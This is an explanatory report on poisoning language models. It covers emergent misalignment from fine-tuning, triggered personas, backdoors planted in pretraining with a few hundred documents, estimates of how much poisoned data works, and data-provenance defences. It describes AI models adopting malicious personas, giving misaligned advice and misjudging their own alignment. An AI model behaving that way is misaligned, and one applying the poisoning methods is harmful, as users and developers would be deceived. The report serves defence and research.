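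The evidence that fine-tuning works through these features is less clear. Vetter and colleagues found that how much a feature had risen during fine-tuning didn't predict how well it steered the model. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also didn't reliably cure it across subjects. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but didn't increase factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did. None of the fine-tuned models had a pattern of faults that matched any single feature, so a misaligned model seems to be a mixture of several bad characters rather than just one.

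Vetter and colleagues also tested whether ordinary human writing could have the same effect. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did. Text in which an assistant misbehaves is apparently much more useful to an attacker than text about evil. Web pages could still be a risk, because the experiment tested only fine-tuning, and pretraining on such pages could work differently.

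### Openly bad character against merely wrong advice

If fine-tuning works by changing a model's character, data that displays a bad character should have a stronger effect than data that is only mistaken. Su and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They took questions about health, careers and cars from Wang and colleagues' collection and had GPT-5 write 6,000 answers per subject in an evil persona. They fine-tuned the models on these answers and, separately for comparison, on the wrong advice that Wang and colleagues had used.

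The models trained on evil answers became strongly misaligned. Those trained on wrong advice had misalignment scores near zero and showed almost no evil character. On a standard test of general knowledge, training on wrong advice lowered scores in every subject area, while training on evil answers left them almost unchanged. Apparently, the evil answers changed the models' character without reducing their knowledge, and the wrong advice mostly taught models to be wrong.

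Part of this contrast comes from the experimental design. GPT-5 had instructions to show overt malice in every answer, so the attitude was already explicit and the model had to extend it from health questions to other questions. In the insecure-code experiment, the model had to infer the attitude from the code, which is a much larger inference. The comparison supports the claim that character spreads more easily than error, but it provides less evidence about whether hidden faults in ordinary-looking data can create a bad character.

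It is harder to explain why wrong advice had almost no effect on these two models when the same kind of data had a large effect on GPT-4o. Model size may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it. Quanta reports that insecure code had a weaker effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4o, and none on the small GPT-4o mini unless the researchers asked it for code. But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama-3.1-8B on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, 23% to 27% of its answers became misaligned. Wang and colleagues mention another team whose 14-billion-parameter model reached 40% while remaining coherent.

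There are several other possible explanations:

- **The data.** Harmful advice points towards ill will, while a plain mistake fits an incompetent assistant just as well. A small model may settle on incompetence, and the fall in general knowledge that Su and colleagues measured fits this idea. A larger model may be better at noticing that the mistakes look deliberate.
- **Who wrote the answers.** GPT-4o wrote the wrong advice itself, so when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on it, the style was already familiar and there was less to learn apart from the wrongness. This can't be essential, because Vetter and colleagues' harmful advice came from a Claude model and still worked on Llama.
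- **The measure.** Vetter and colleagues counted answers that a judge rated below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Su and colleagues reported a score that rises only for clear intent to harm or for illegal or unethical suggestions. If 4% of answers scored 90 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 3.6, which looks like nothing on a chart. However, Wang and colleagues used a similarly strict definition and still found a large effect in GPT-4o.
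- **The training recipe.** Su and colleagues trained for three passes over the data and Vetter and colleagues for one, with other settings that may also have differed.

The data is the most likely explanation, perhaps combined with model size, but none of these studies varied the data, the model and the measure one at a time. Su and colleagues' near-zero result therefore doesn't show a team that fine-tunes small models that its models are protected against bad advice in general.

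An earlier experiment described in *Conditional misalignment* makes a stronger case that models infer a character from scattered facts. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions shared a distinctive formatting instruction. When a prompt included that instruction, the model sometimes gave its name as Hitler and gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but otherwise it behaved normally. Liking Wagner is neither wrong nor harmful, so the misaligned behaviour can only have come from the character that the answers had in common.

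### How a context becomes a trigger

The researchers in the Hitler experiment chose the formatting instruction as a trigger, but no one chose a trigger in the next two experiments. *Conditional misalignment* tested a common remedy for bad training data, diluting it with good data.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and harmless recipes for dishes without fish. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which the poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. They then asked the models eight standard questions in pairs. One question in each pair was generic, such as how to make money quickly, and the other related to fish or the sea. They collected 100 answers to each question.

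The generic questions produced no misaligned answers at any mixture. With 20% poisonous recipes, 4.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when the question was about making money in the maritime industry, 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% when the question was about guests for a seafood dinner. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so it would have passed an ordinary evaluation.

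The training generalised in two ways. The trigger widened from fish recipes to anything connected with the sea, and the behaviour widened from poisoning dinners to a generally bad character. The rates are low, and the published examples are three selected questions. Even so, a tester would have to think of asking about the sea, and seeing no bad answers in 100 tries would only rule out rates above about 3%.

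Dilution might create such a trigger because of how it affects the loss. When every training example is bad, becoming a worse character everywhere lowers the loss on all of them. When four out of five examples are good, the same change makes the good examples less probable, which raises the loss on them. A model that is bad around fish and good elsewhere fits both parts of the data. *Conditional misalignment* divides the effect of fine-tuning into a general shift in behaviour and a shift tied to features of the context. Good data counteracts the general shift, but it provides no training signal against the context-dependent shift if no good examples share the context.

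The second experiment mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The code differed from the conversations in subject, format and style, so many cues could distinguish the two. The researchers asked the standard questions with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model to write its answer inside Python code. The table gives the results of both experiments and of a retest of the educational dataset.

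| Model and training data | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, educational insecure code | near 0% | 7.1% |

The coding prompt contains nothing sinister, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under it. Diluting the insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under this prompt only from 25.0% to 22.3%, while the rate on ordinary prompts stayed below 0.4%. Some misalignment remained with as little as 5% insecure code. Wang and colleagues, who used ordinary questions, had needed about 75% insecure code to see even mild misalignment, so a developer who tests without the context that triggers misalignment is likely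 to set the safe threshold too high.

The educational dataset, which had seemed to be a clean control, has the same problem. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers when a question included a similar note about classroom use, while GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time. Stating a purpose in the training requests had kept the bad behaviour out of ordinary conversation but did not always prevent it.

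A context can become a trigger even when the training data contains no good examples. In the original insecure-code experiment, which used none, coding cues in the question raised GPT-4o's misalignment rate from 20% to 65%. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property* (2026) trained models only on harmful medical answers, with a trigger in every prompt. The models then gave misaligned answers 0% to 1% of the time without the trigger and 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with it. The contrast between good and bad examples therefore can't be the only cause. The model's original good behaviour may provide the same contrast. If a distinctive cue comes with every bad example, a change tied to that cue is enough to fit the data, so training doesn't need to change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

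Such a trigger can also arise by accident. If a developer buys a dataset from a careless vendor and mixes it with good data, the resulting model may behave badly only when a prompt uses the vendor's format.

### How much of this is really a persona?

Some researchers think the convenient talk of villains and bad characters is misleading. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning spreads misbehaviour from the training data to similar prompts, and doesn't switch the model to an evil persona. They say that one can predict before training begins how far the misbehaviour will spread.

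Li and colleagues took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and ran them through models before any harmful fine-tuning. They measured each prompt's distance from the training data as 1 − cos(*h*, *c*), where *h* is the model's activation for the prompt and *c* is the average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they had a judge score how evil each answer was. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always scored higher. For the models without harmful fine-tuning, it was −0.07. When the researchers instead prompted a model to be evil, distance made no difference.

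Researchers also rewrote medical advice datasets as code, and code datasets as advice, while keeping the content. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. Internal directions for misalignment were similar between models trained on medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77) but unrelated between models trained on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code model's direction from a medical-advice model made its misalignment worse.

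These results count strongly against a single evil persona that takes over everywhere. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best-performing layer of each model, and both choices make the correlation look stronger than it is for single prompts. In three of their four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to misbehave, though this didn't explain the insecure-code results. More importantly, distance predicts where the misbehaviour appears but doesn't explain its content. Closeness to buggy code might explain why a prompt gets a buggy answer, but something else must connect bugs with enslaving humanity. A persona that is stronger in some contexts than in others would fit both sets of findings, and the fish recipes also support this explanation.

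Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that fine-tuning may also damage a model's general ability to play characters. They asked models from four families to play 100 different people and, as each person, answer a 30-item questionnaire on moral values ten times, rating each item from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it did so 73% of the time, and after fine-tuning on secure code, 48%. The characters had become cruder and also less stable, since a model playing the same person more often contradicted its earlier answer to the same item.

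Much of that instability comes from fine-tuning itself. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. The drop was larger with insecure code in all four model families, and a general loss of ability doesn't explain the difference, because scores on a knowledge test didn't fall detectably. Costa and Vicente think the collapse in consistency can accompany a shift towards a darker character. If they are right, a poisoned model may be erratic as well as malicious, and testing it with each question only once could easily miss the malicious answers.

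A model with a consistently misaligned persona would presumably also identify itself as misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned one every time, although all three frequently gave harmful answers. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly for 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones.

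This could mean that some datasets change a model's behaviour without changing how it describes itself. Early measurements of the models' activations support this, since the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were almost unrelated. But a deceitful character would also claim to be harmless, so the questionnaire alone can't rule out a coherent bad persona. It does show that a model's self-assessment is a poor safety test. GPT-4o rated its own alignment low, which gave Betley's team a useful warning, but a defender with a different model or dataset might get false reassurance.

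The training method also matters. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, while low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which is much cheaper. Drake and Eberstadt applied both methods to Qwen2.5-32B with the same insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after low-rank training and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. Internally, low-rank training moved the model towards the direction for a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved it slightly away.

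They explain this by capacity. A model with few adjustable parameters can't easily learn the specific skill of writing subtly insecure code, so it learns the persona instead, which is easier and still lowers the loss. When all the parameters can be adjusted, the model learns the skill itself. This explanation keeps the persona account but makes it depend on how many parameters can be adjusted, which would fill the gap left by the toy calculation.

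The condition doesn't hold everywhere. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the same model's answers misaligned, and Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment by fully fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt studied a single family of models, and some of their results come from a single training run. They also found evidence that the persona direction isn't the whole mechanism. When they pushed the model away from that direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%, with an increase in all three runs. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset with one training method and then trains the real model with another may get a very different result.

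## Estimating how much poisoned data is needed

Some experiments suggest that poisoning a model takes a fixed number of examples, and others suggest that it takes a fixed share of the training data. The difference matters to defenders because it determines who could carry out an attack. An attacker could write 250 web pages alone, but one who needed 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining corpus would have to get 10 billion tokens past the developer's filters. The most precise results concern narrow backdoors. The figures for persona shifts are scattered, and all of them come from fine-tuning.

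### The 250-document result

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the data. Large models would then be relatively safe, because they train on more text and an attacker would need more documents to reach the same percentage. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

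They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they tried scattering 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they repeated every run with three random starting conditions, for a total of 72 models.

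The poisoned data was meant to make all 72 models write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Researchers can measure this as soon as pretraining ends. They couldn't measure a backdoor for harmful requests at that point, because a model that has had no safety training continues harmful text with or without the trigger.

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing every token at random from 50 equally likely ones.

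The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, and with 250 the rise was above 200 by the end of training. The team tested no number in between, so the threshold for this payload is somewhere from 100 to 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard 12 billion. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poison fraction differed by a factor of about 22. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same documents would make up about 0.000004%, but that corpus is nearly 40 times as large as any in the experiment.

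### Checks with other payloads and with fine-tuning

Making a model produce gibberish is an unusually crude attack, so Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning that makes it switch from English to German. To avoid training from scratch, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen.

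The number of poisoned samples needed depended somewhat on how they were spread across the training data. Models learn in batches, updating their parameters after each one, and they needed more poisoned samples when each batch contained many of them. The team suspects that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates, so putting many poisoned samples in the same batch wastes some of them. Poison from the web would normally be spread thinly, so an attacker would need fewer samples.

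In fine-tuning, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. One of these models, trained on a set of 1,000 examples that included 100 poisoned ones, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests, refused every untriggered one and behaved normally on 93% of near-miss triggers.

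They repeated the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The success rate for the switch to German passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the sets of 1,000, raising the learning rate (the size of each update) to 16 times its lowest value cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

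Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for the switch to German:

success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the poison count. Solving for the count that gives a success rate *s*:

*β* = ln[ln(*n*/2) ÷ ln(1/*s*)] ÷ ln(1/0.9)

Dataset size is inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect on the number of poisoned examples required. For a success rate of 80%, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies that number by about 1.17. The constant 0.9 is rounded too coarsely to predict exact counts, but it cancels out of this ratio. The researchers warn against using this formula for datasets a thousand times larger, because many other formulas would fit the same range about as well.

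None of these payloads is a persona. In the pretraining experiments, the models learned to produce gibberish or switch languages, which requires no new values or goals. Compliance with harmful requests, which the team tested only in fine-tuning, is broader but still concerns one kind of request. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also measured the 250-document backdoor directly after pretraining. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer in English, the switch to German almost disappeared. An attacker may therefore need more than 250 documents for a backdoor that lasts until release.

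The pretraining data for *Gaperon* (2025), a publicly released suite of English-French models, contains 25,600 poisoned samples for each of two language-switching triggers. That is about a hundred times the number that Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. Researchers can use the suite to test detectors, but not to find how few samples would have been enough, because the number was the same throughout.

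### A harder payload needs more

Hu and colleagues planted a download-and-run command, which is a better guide to what a serious attacker would want, and they measured it after all the later stages of training. Their main experiments poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. The smallest amount they tested was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. At that average of about 200 tokens per document, the main experiments used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents.

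The file-path trigger reached its 92.7% success rate at the 0.1% dose. The team tested lower doses only with the weaker rare-string trigger, and only in one 4-billion-parameter model per dose.

| Poison fraction | Poisoned tokens | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% |

The lowest dose can't really have worked better than the middle one, because 0.8% and 1.4% of about 1,000 test requests are only around 8 and 14 requests, and results varied a good deal between training runs. The 20.0% also comes from a favourable run, since the average over three runs at that dose was 10.5%. These low rates aren't comparable with the 92.7%, because the trigger and the test requests both changed. The file-path trigger might work much better at a low dose, but the experiments don't include that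 case.

Hu and colleagues' lowest dose was about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Souly and colleagues' poison reliably produced gibberish, while Hu and colleagues' produced a working command for about one request in 70, with 32 tries at each. The second task was harder because the model had to reproduce an exact command in a conversation format that the poison never used, and the association had to survive three further stages of training. The comparison can't show how much each of these differences mattered. It does show that an attacker with a more ambitious aim can't assume that the figure of 250 documents, which was measured for one payload, applies.

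### Larger models are not harder to poison

Souly and colleagues found no sign that larger models need more poisoned data, testing models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If larger models did need more, the biggest developers would have some natural protection. But in the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on more clean data. They may have learned faster from each poisoned document while the extra clean text weakened what they learned, and these two effects could have cancelled out.

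Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which isolates the effect of size. The same amount of poison was more effective in larger models. The success rate of the rare-string trigger rose from 2.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 4.0% at 1.7 billion and 10.5% at 4 billion, and that of the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% to 92.7%. Souly and colleagues cite a study by Bowen and colleagues that also concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning.

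Results on model size are more mixed for fine-tuning. Lamerton and Roger found that the political loyalty they trained into three models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, appeared about equally often in each. They used the full training set for all three, so they might have missed a difference that would show with less data. By contrast, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that an attack that gives a model a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion worked better in larger versions of Google's Gemma 3.

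None of these studies found that larger models need more poisoned data, and some found that they need less, which is a reason not to rely on size as a defence. These results may not hold for frontier models, because the largest model in the pretraining experiments had only 13 billion parameters.

### How much bad data shifts a persona

For persona shifts, researchers have usually kept the size of the fine-tuning set fixed and replaced some good answers with bad ones. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) was subtly wrong. Insecure code had to make up 75% of the set (4,500 examples) to produce a mild effect. They don't regard these figures as a lower bound. With 5% bad data (300 examples), their test of behaviour still showed no misalignment, but the internal feature they linked to a toxic persona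 was already more active.

A similar experiment gave a higher threshold. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with wrong answers making up between 10% and 90% of the set. Their charts show a noticeable loss of moral alignment only above 75% wrong answers, and no loss for code. The paper's text is inconsistent about the effects of 10% to 25% wrong data, which the results section calls insignificant but the discussion describes as a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers.

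The charts match the results section, so the higher threshold is probably the one they found. It may still be too high, because they tested the models at temperature 0, where a model almost always gives its most likely answer. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question maliciously would nearly always look harmless in that test. Wang and colleagues detected misaligned health models at 25% poisoned data, with the same base model and number of examples, so a team that fine-tunes on health advice shouldn't treat 75% as safe.

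Much smaller amounts are enough when the test includes a cue from the bad data. In *Conditional misalignment*, 5% insecure code was enough under the coding prompt. In the Hitler experiment, the 90 persona examples made up 2.9% of the training set. When the prompt included the formatting instruction, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Training went through the data seven times, so each model had 90 × 7 = 630 exposures, counting each reading of a persona example as one exposure.

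Su and colleagues trained their persona switch on 500 triggered and 500 untriggered examples for each trait, so the poison fraction was 50% if only the triggered examples count as poison. An attacker who wants the trait to stay hidden might have to supply the untriggered examples too, although ordinary clean data could partly replace them. The experiment shows that 500 triggered examples are enough under these conditions, but not whether 50 would be.

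The lowest threshold for an untriggered trait comes from a very small model. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to be sycophantic and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned well-behaved copies on 100 to 8,000 of those lists. At about 250 lists, the rate of sycophantic answers jumped by more than 50 percentage points to about 94%, and changed little with more lists.

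The jump between 100 and 250 lists could be sudden or a steep but smooth rise, because no sizes in between were tested. If it is sudden, a defender might see no gradual warning. A small text-matching program judged the answers, which is a crude way to recognise sycophancy. Every fine-tuning example was also poisoned, so we can't infer from the result how many poisoned examples a larger, mostly clean dataset would need. The result is best read as evidence that thresholds can exist, and the number 250 has no connection with the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment.

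### Why the figures conflict

Estimates of how much poisoned data is needed range from under 3% to over 75% of the fine-tuning set, even though several teams used GPT-4o or closely related models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams tested.

The most important difference is whether the test contained a trigger, which explains much of the gap between the 75% insecure code that Wang and colleagues needed and the 5% in *Conditional misalignment*. The clean data also differed. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so the model saw good and bad answers to the same kind of request. *Conditional misalignment* mixed insecure code with general conversation, so the insecure code was 5% of the dataset but 100% of the coding examples. Someone who checks a purchased dataset should therefore calculate the share of bad examples within each topic and format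 as well as the overall share.

Estimates also differ because they come from different stages of training. Fine-tuning sets often have only a few thousand examples, so even a small number of poisoned examples is a large fraction, and each may be repeated several times. In pretraining, a few hundred documents are a negligible fraction, the model usually trains on each one only once, and the effect has to last through all later training. An estimate from one stage therefore doesn't apply to the other, whether it is given as a count or a fraction.

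The amount of poisoned data needed also depends on how selective the backdoor must be. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-sentence backdoor worked every time after 896 examples, but making misfires rare took about 18 times as many. For the political loyalty, their diluted training runs used about 48,000 exposures to poisoned examples. They didn't try fewer in those runs, so fewer might also have worked.

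Finally, the teams set different standards for success. The file-path backdoor succeeds if at least one of 32 tries produces the command, while a model calling itself Hitler 31% of the time counted as a striking result. Getting some misaligned answers takes less poisoned data than making a model misbehave most of the time.

### Does the count or the fraction decide?

Most of the persona experiments can't show whether the effect depends on the share of bad examples or the number of them, because they varied both together. In a dataset of 6,000 examples, raising the share of bad examples from 25% to 75% also raises their number from 1,500 to 4,500. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the total size of the dataset.

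Draganov and colleagues tested how much poisoned data it takes to change a model's sentiment without a trigger. They had one model write short answers to ordinary requests while under instructions to love Catholicism, removed answers that referred to it, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 on the rest. They then counted how often the fine-tuned model named Catholicism when asked for its favourite religion or a similar preference. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so the fraction seemed to matter rather than the count, which they note contradicts the finding of Souly and colleagues.

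A simple calculation suggests how both results can be right. Suppose a fraction *f* of the training examples show a trait, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes these from the clean examples. If the model shows the trait with probability *q*, its average loss from this choice is

−*f* ln *q* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest when *q* = *f*. Doubling both the clean and the poisoned data leaves *f* unchanged, so the same behaviour still minimises the loss. Adding only clean examples lowers *f*, so an attacker has to add poisoned examples in proportion as the clean data grows.

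If every poisoned example contains a trigger and no clean example does, the model can learn one probability for triggered prompts and another for the rest. The loss on triggered prompts is then −ln *q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1 however much clean data there is. The attacker therefore only needs enough poisoned examples for the model to associate the trigger with the poisoned behavior.

The calculation simplifies real training, which stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Clean data can also slowly erode a triggered behaviour, even without containing the trigger. And the calculation can't predict how often a model will name Catholicism, since the poisoned answers never mention it. But it fits the broad pattern in the experiments. The effect of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned examples in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, which all used triggers, and on the fraction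 of poisoned data in the sentiment experiment, which used none.

The loyalty runs are an intermediate case because their trigger is a situation rather than a string. Lamerton and Roger kept the number of exposures at about 48,000 and diluted them with increasing numbers of ordinary conversations. The loyalty appeared in 61.5% of the intended conversations when the poison fraction was 12.5%, in 64.5% at 6.25% and in 55.5% at 3.125%. Each figure comes from 200 test conversations, so these differences could easily be chance. The number of exposures therefore seems to matter more than the poison fraction here too, at least over this fourfold range of fractions.

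Other results suggest that this rule is only a rough guide. In *Conditional misalignment*, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% hardly changed GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding prompt, but it raised GPT-4.1's from 31.2% to 43.3%. On some questions the rate peaked at a middle fraction and then fell, so more poison doesn't always mean a stronger effect. The content of the poison also matters. When Draganov and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, the model named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended requests, in a dataset of the same size, it did so less than 20% of the time. Their evidence that the fraction determines the effect comes from only one target, one student model, and two dataset sizes.

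For a hidden behaviour, a defender should estimate how many poisoned examples could get in, because a high percentage of clean data gives little assurance. A fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples that is 99.9% clean can still contain 100 poisoned ones, which is more than GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn the switch to German. A large majority of good examples in the same context offers some protection against a change of character in every conversation, but it doesn't rule out a triggered persona shift, which is harder to notice.

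### The figures side by side

The table gives the main results, which are amounts of poisoned data that worked in particular experiments. Most are not the smallest amounts that could work. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Study | Stage and model | Payload | Poison count | Poison fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | Triggered gibberish | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens in the largest model | Worked at every size; 100 documents failed |
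| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Triggered switch to German | 50 to 90 | 5% to 9% of 1,000; 0.05% to 0.09% of 100,000 | Success above 80% |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, 4 billion parameters | Command, file-path trigger | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% | 92.7% within 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, 4 billion parameters | Command, rare-string trigger | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% | 1.4% within 32 tries |
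| Lamerton and Roger | Fine-tuning, 7 billion parameters | Fixed sentence | 896 | – | 100% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Fine-tuning, 7 billion parameters | Conditional political loyalty | About 48,000 exposures | 3.125% to 12.5% | 55.5% to 64.5% |
| Su and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 8 and 14 billion parameters | Triggered persona | 500 | 50% | Strong trait with the trigger, near baseline without it |
| *Conditional misalignment* | Fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 | Hitler persona, triggered by a format | 90 | 2.9% | Claimed the name 31% of the time; 11% misaligned answers |
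| *Conditional misalignment* | Fine-tuning, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Misalignment, triggered by coding cues | – | 5% | Some misaligned answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-4o | Misalignment without a trigger | 1,500 for health, 4,500 for code | 25% for health, 75% for code | Misalignment appeared |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-4o | Misalignment without a trigger | More than 4,500 | More than 75% | Noticeable, except for code |
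| Draganov and colleagues | Fine-tuning, Gemma 3 | Sentiment without a trigger | 2,000 or 4,000 | 40% in both cases | About equally strong |
| Vir and Bhatnagar | Fine-tuning, GPT-2 | Sycophancy without a trigger | About 250 | 100% | About 94% sycophantic answers |

None of these studies planted a persona through pretraining, at any model size. They therefore give no count, fraction or success rate for an attacker who can only publish web pages and wants to change a model's character, which is the estimate a defender of a large model would most like to have. The pretraining rows stop at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. The evidence from large commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, covers only fine-tuning.

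The triggered persona rows also don't show the minimum number of poisoned examples needed. Ninety were enough among 3,000 clean examples, but nobody in these studies repeated the test with 300,000 clean examples or reduced the 90 until the persona disappeared. If a triggered persona behaves like a triggered change of language, about the same number would still be enough in the larger set. This assumption is reasonable for planning a defence, but untested.

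## Controlling where training data comes from

A small amount of poisoned data may still affect a model trained mostly on clean data, so defenders have to try to keep it out. They can first do this when they decide whose data to accept. The table lists the main ways data enters training, the usual control for each, and what gets past that control.

| Route | Who can insert data | Main controls | What gets past them |
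|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | Dated snapshots, a delay before use | Text that no one notices or removes |
| Public datasets | Contributors, and buyers of expired web addresses | Hashes, signed releases | Poison in the original version |
| Paid annotators | Contractors, vendors, thieves of their accounts | Signed submissions, overlapping assignments | Bad examples from a trusted person |
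| User feedback | Any user | Limits per account | One person with many accounts |
| Text written by other models | Whoever trained the model or chose its prompts | Records of the model and prompts | Traits that leave no visible sign in the text |
| Downloaded checkpoints (saved copies of a model) | The publisher, or anyone who altered the file | Signatures, an account of the training | A backdoor that the publisher planted or missed |
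| The team's own staff | Employees, thieves of their logins | Two-person approval, a log of changes | Two people who collude, or a careless reviewer |

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing even one letter of the file changes the fingerprint. Suppose the town library's staff store the hash of every forum page they review in March. If a page's hash is different when they download it again in June, the page has changed, and they can discard it or review it again.

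Anyone who can alter the data may be able to replace a hash stored beside it. A *digital signature* prevents this, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK advise developers to have the original data signed, and to have each person who revises it sign the revision. Their advice also covers data for fine-tuning and human feedback.

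They also recommend an append-only log, to which staff can add entries but from which they can't remove any. One common design gives each entry a hash that depends on the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. Editing an old entry changes its hash and every later one, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the edit. The NSA and its partners advise the team to abort a training run and audit the whole signed database of training data if the database fails its check before the run.

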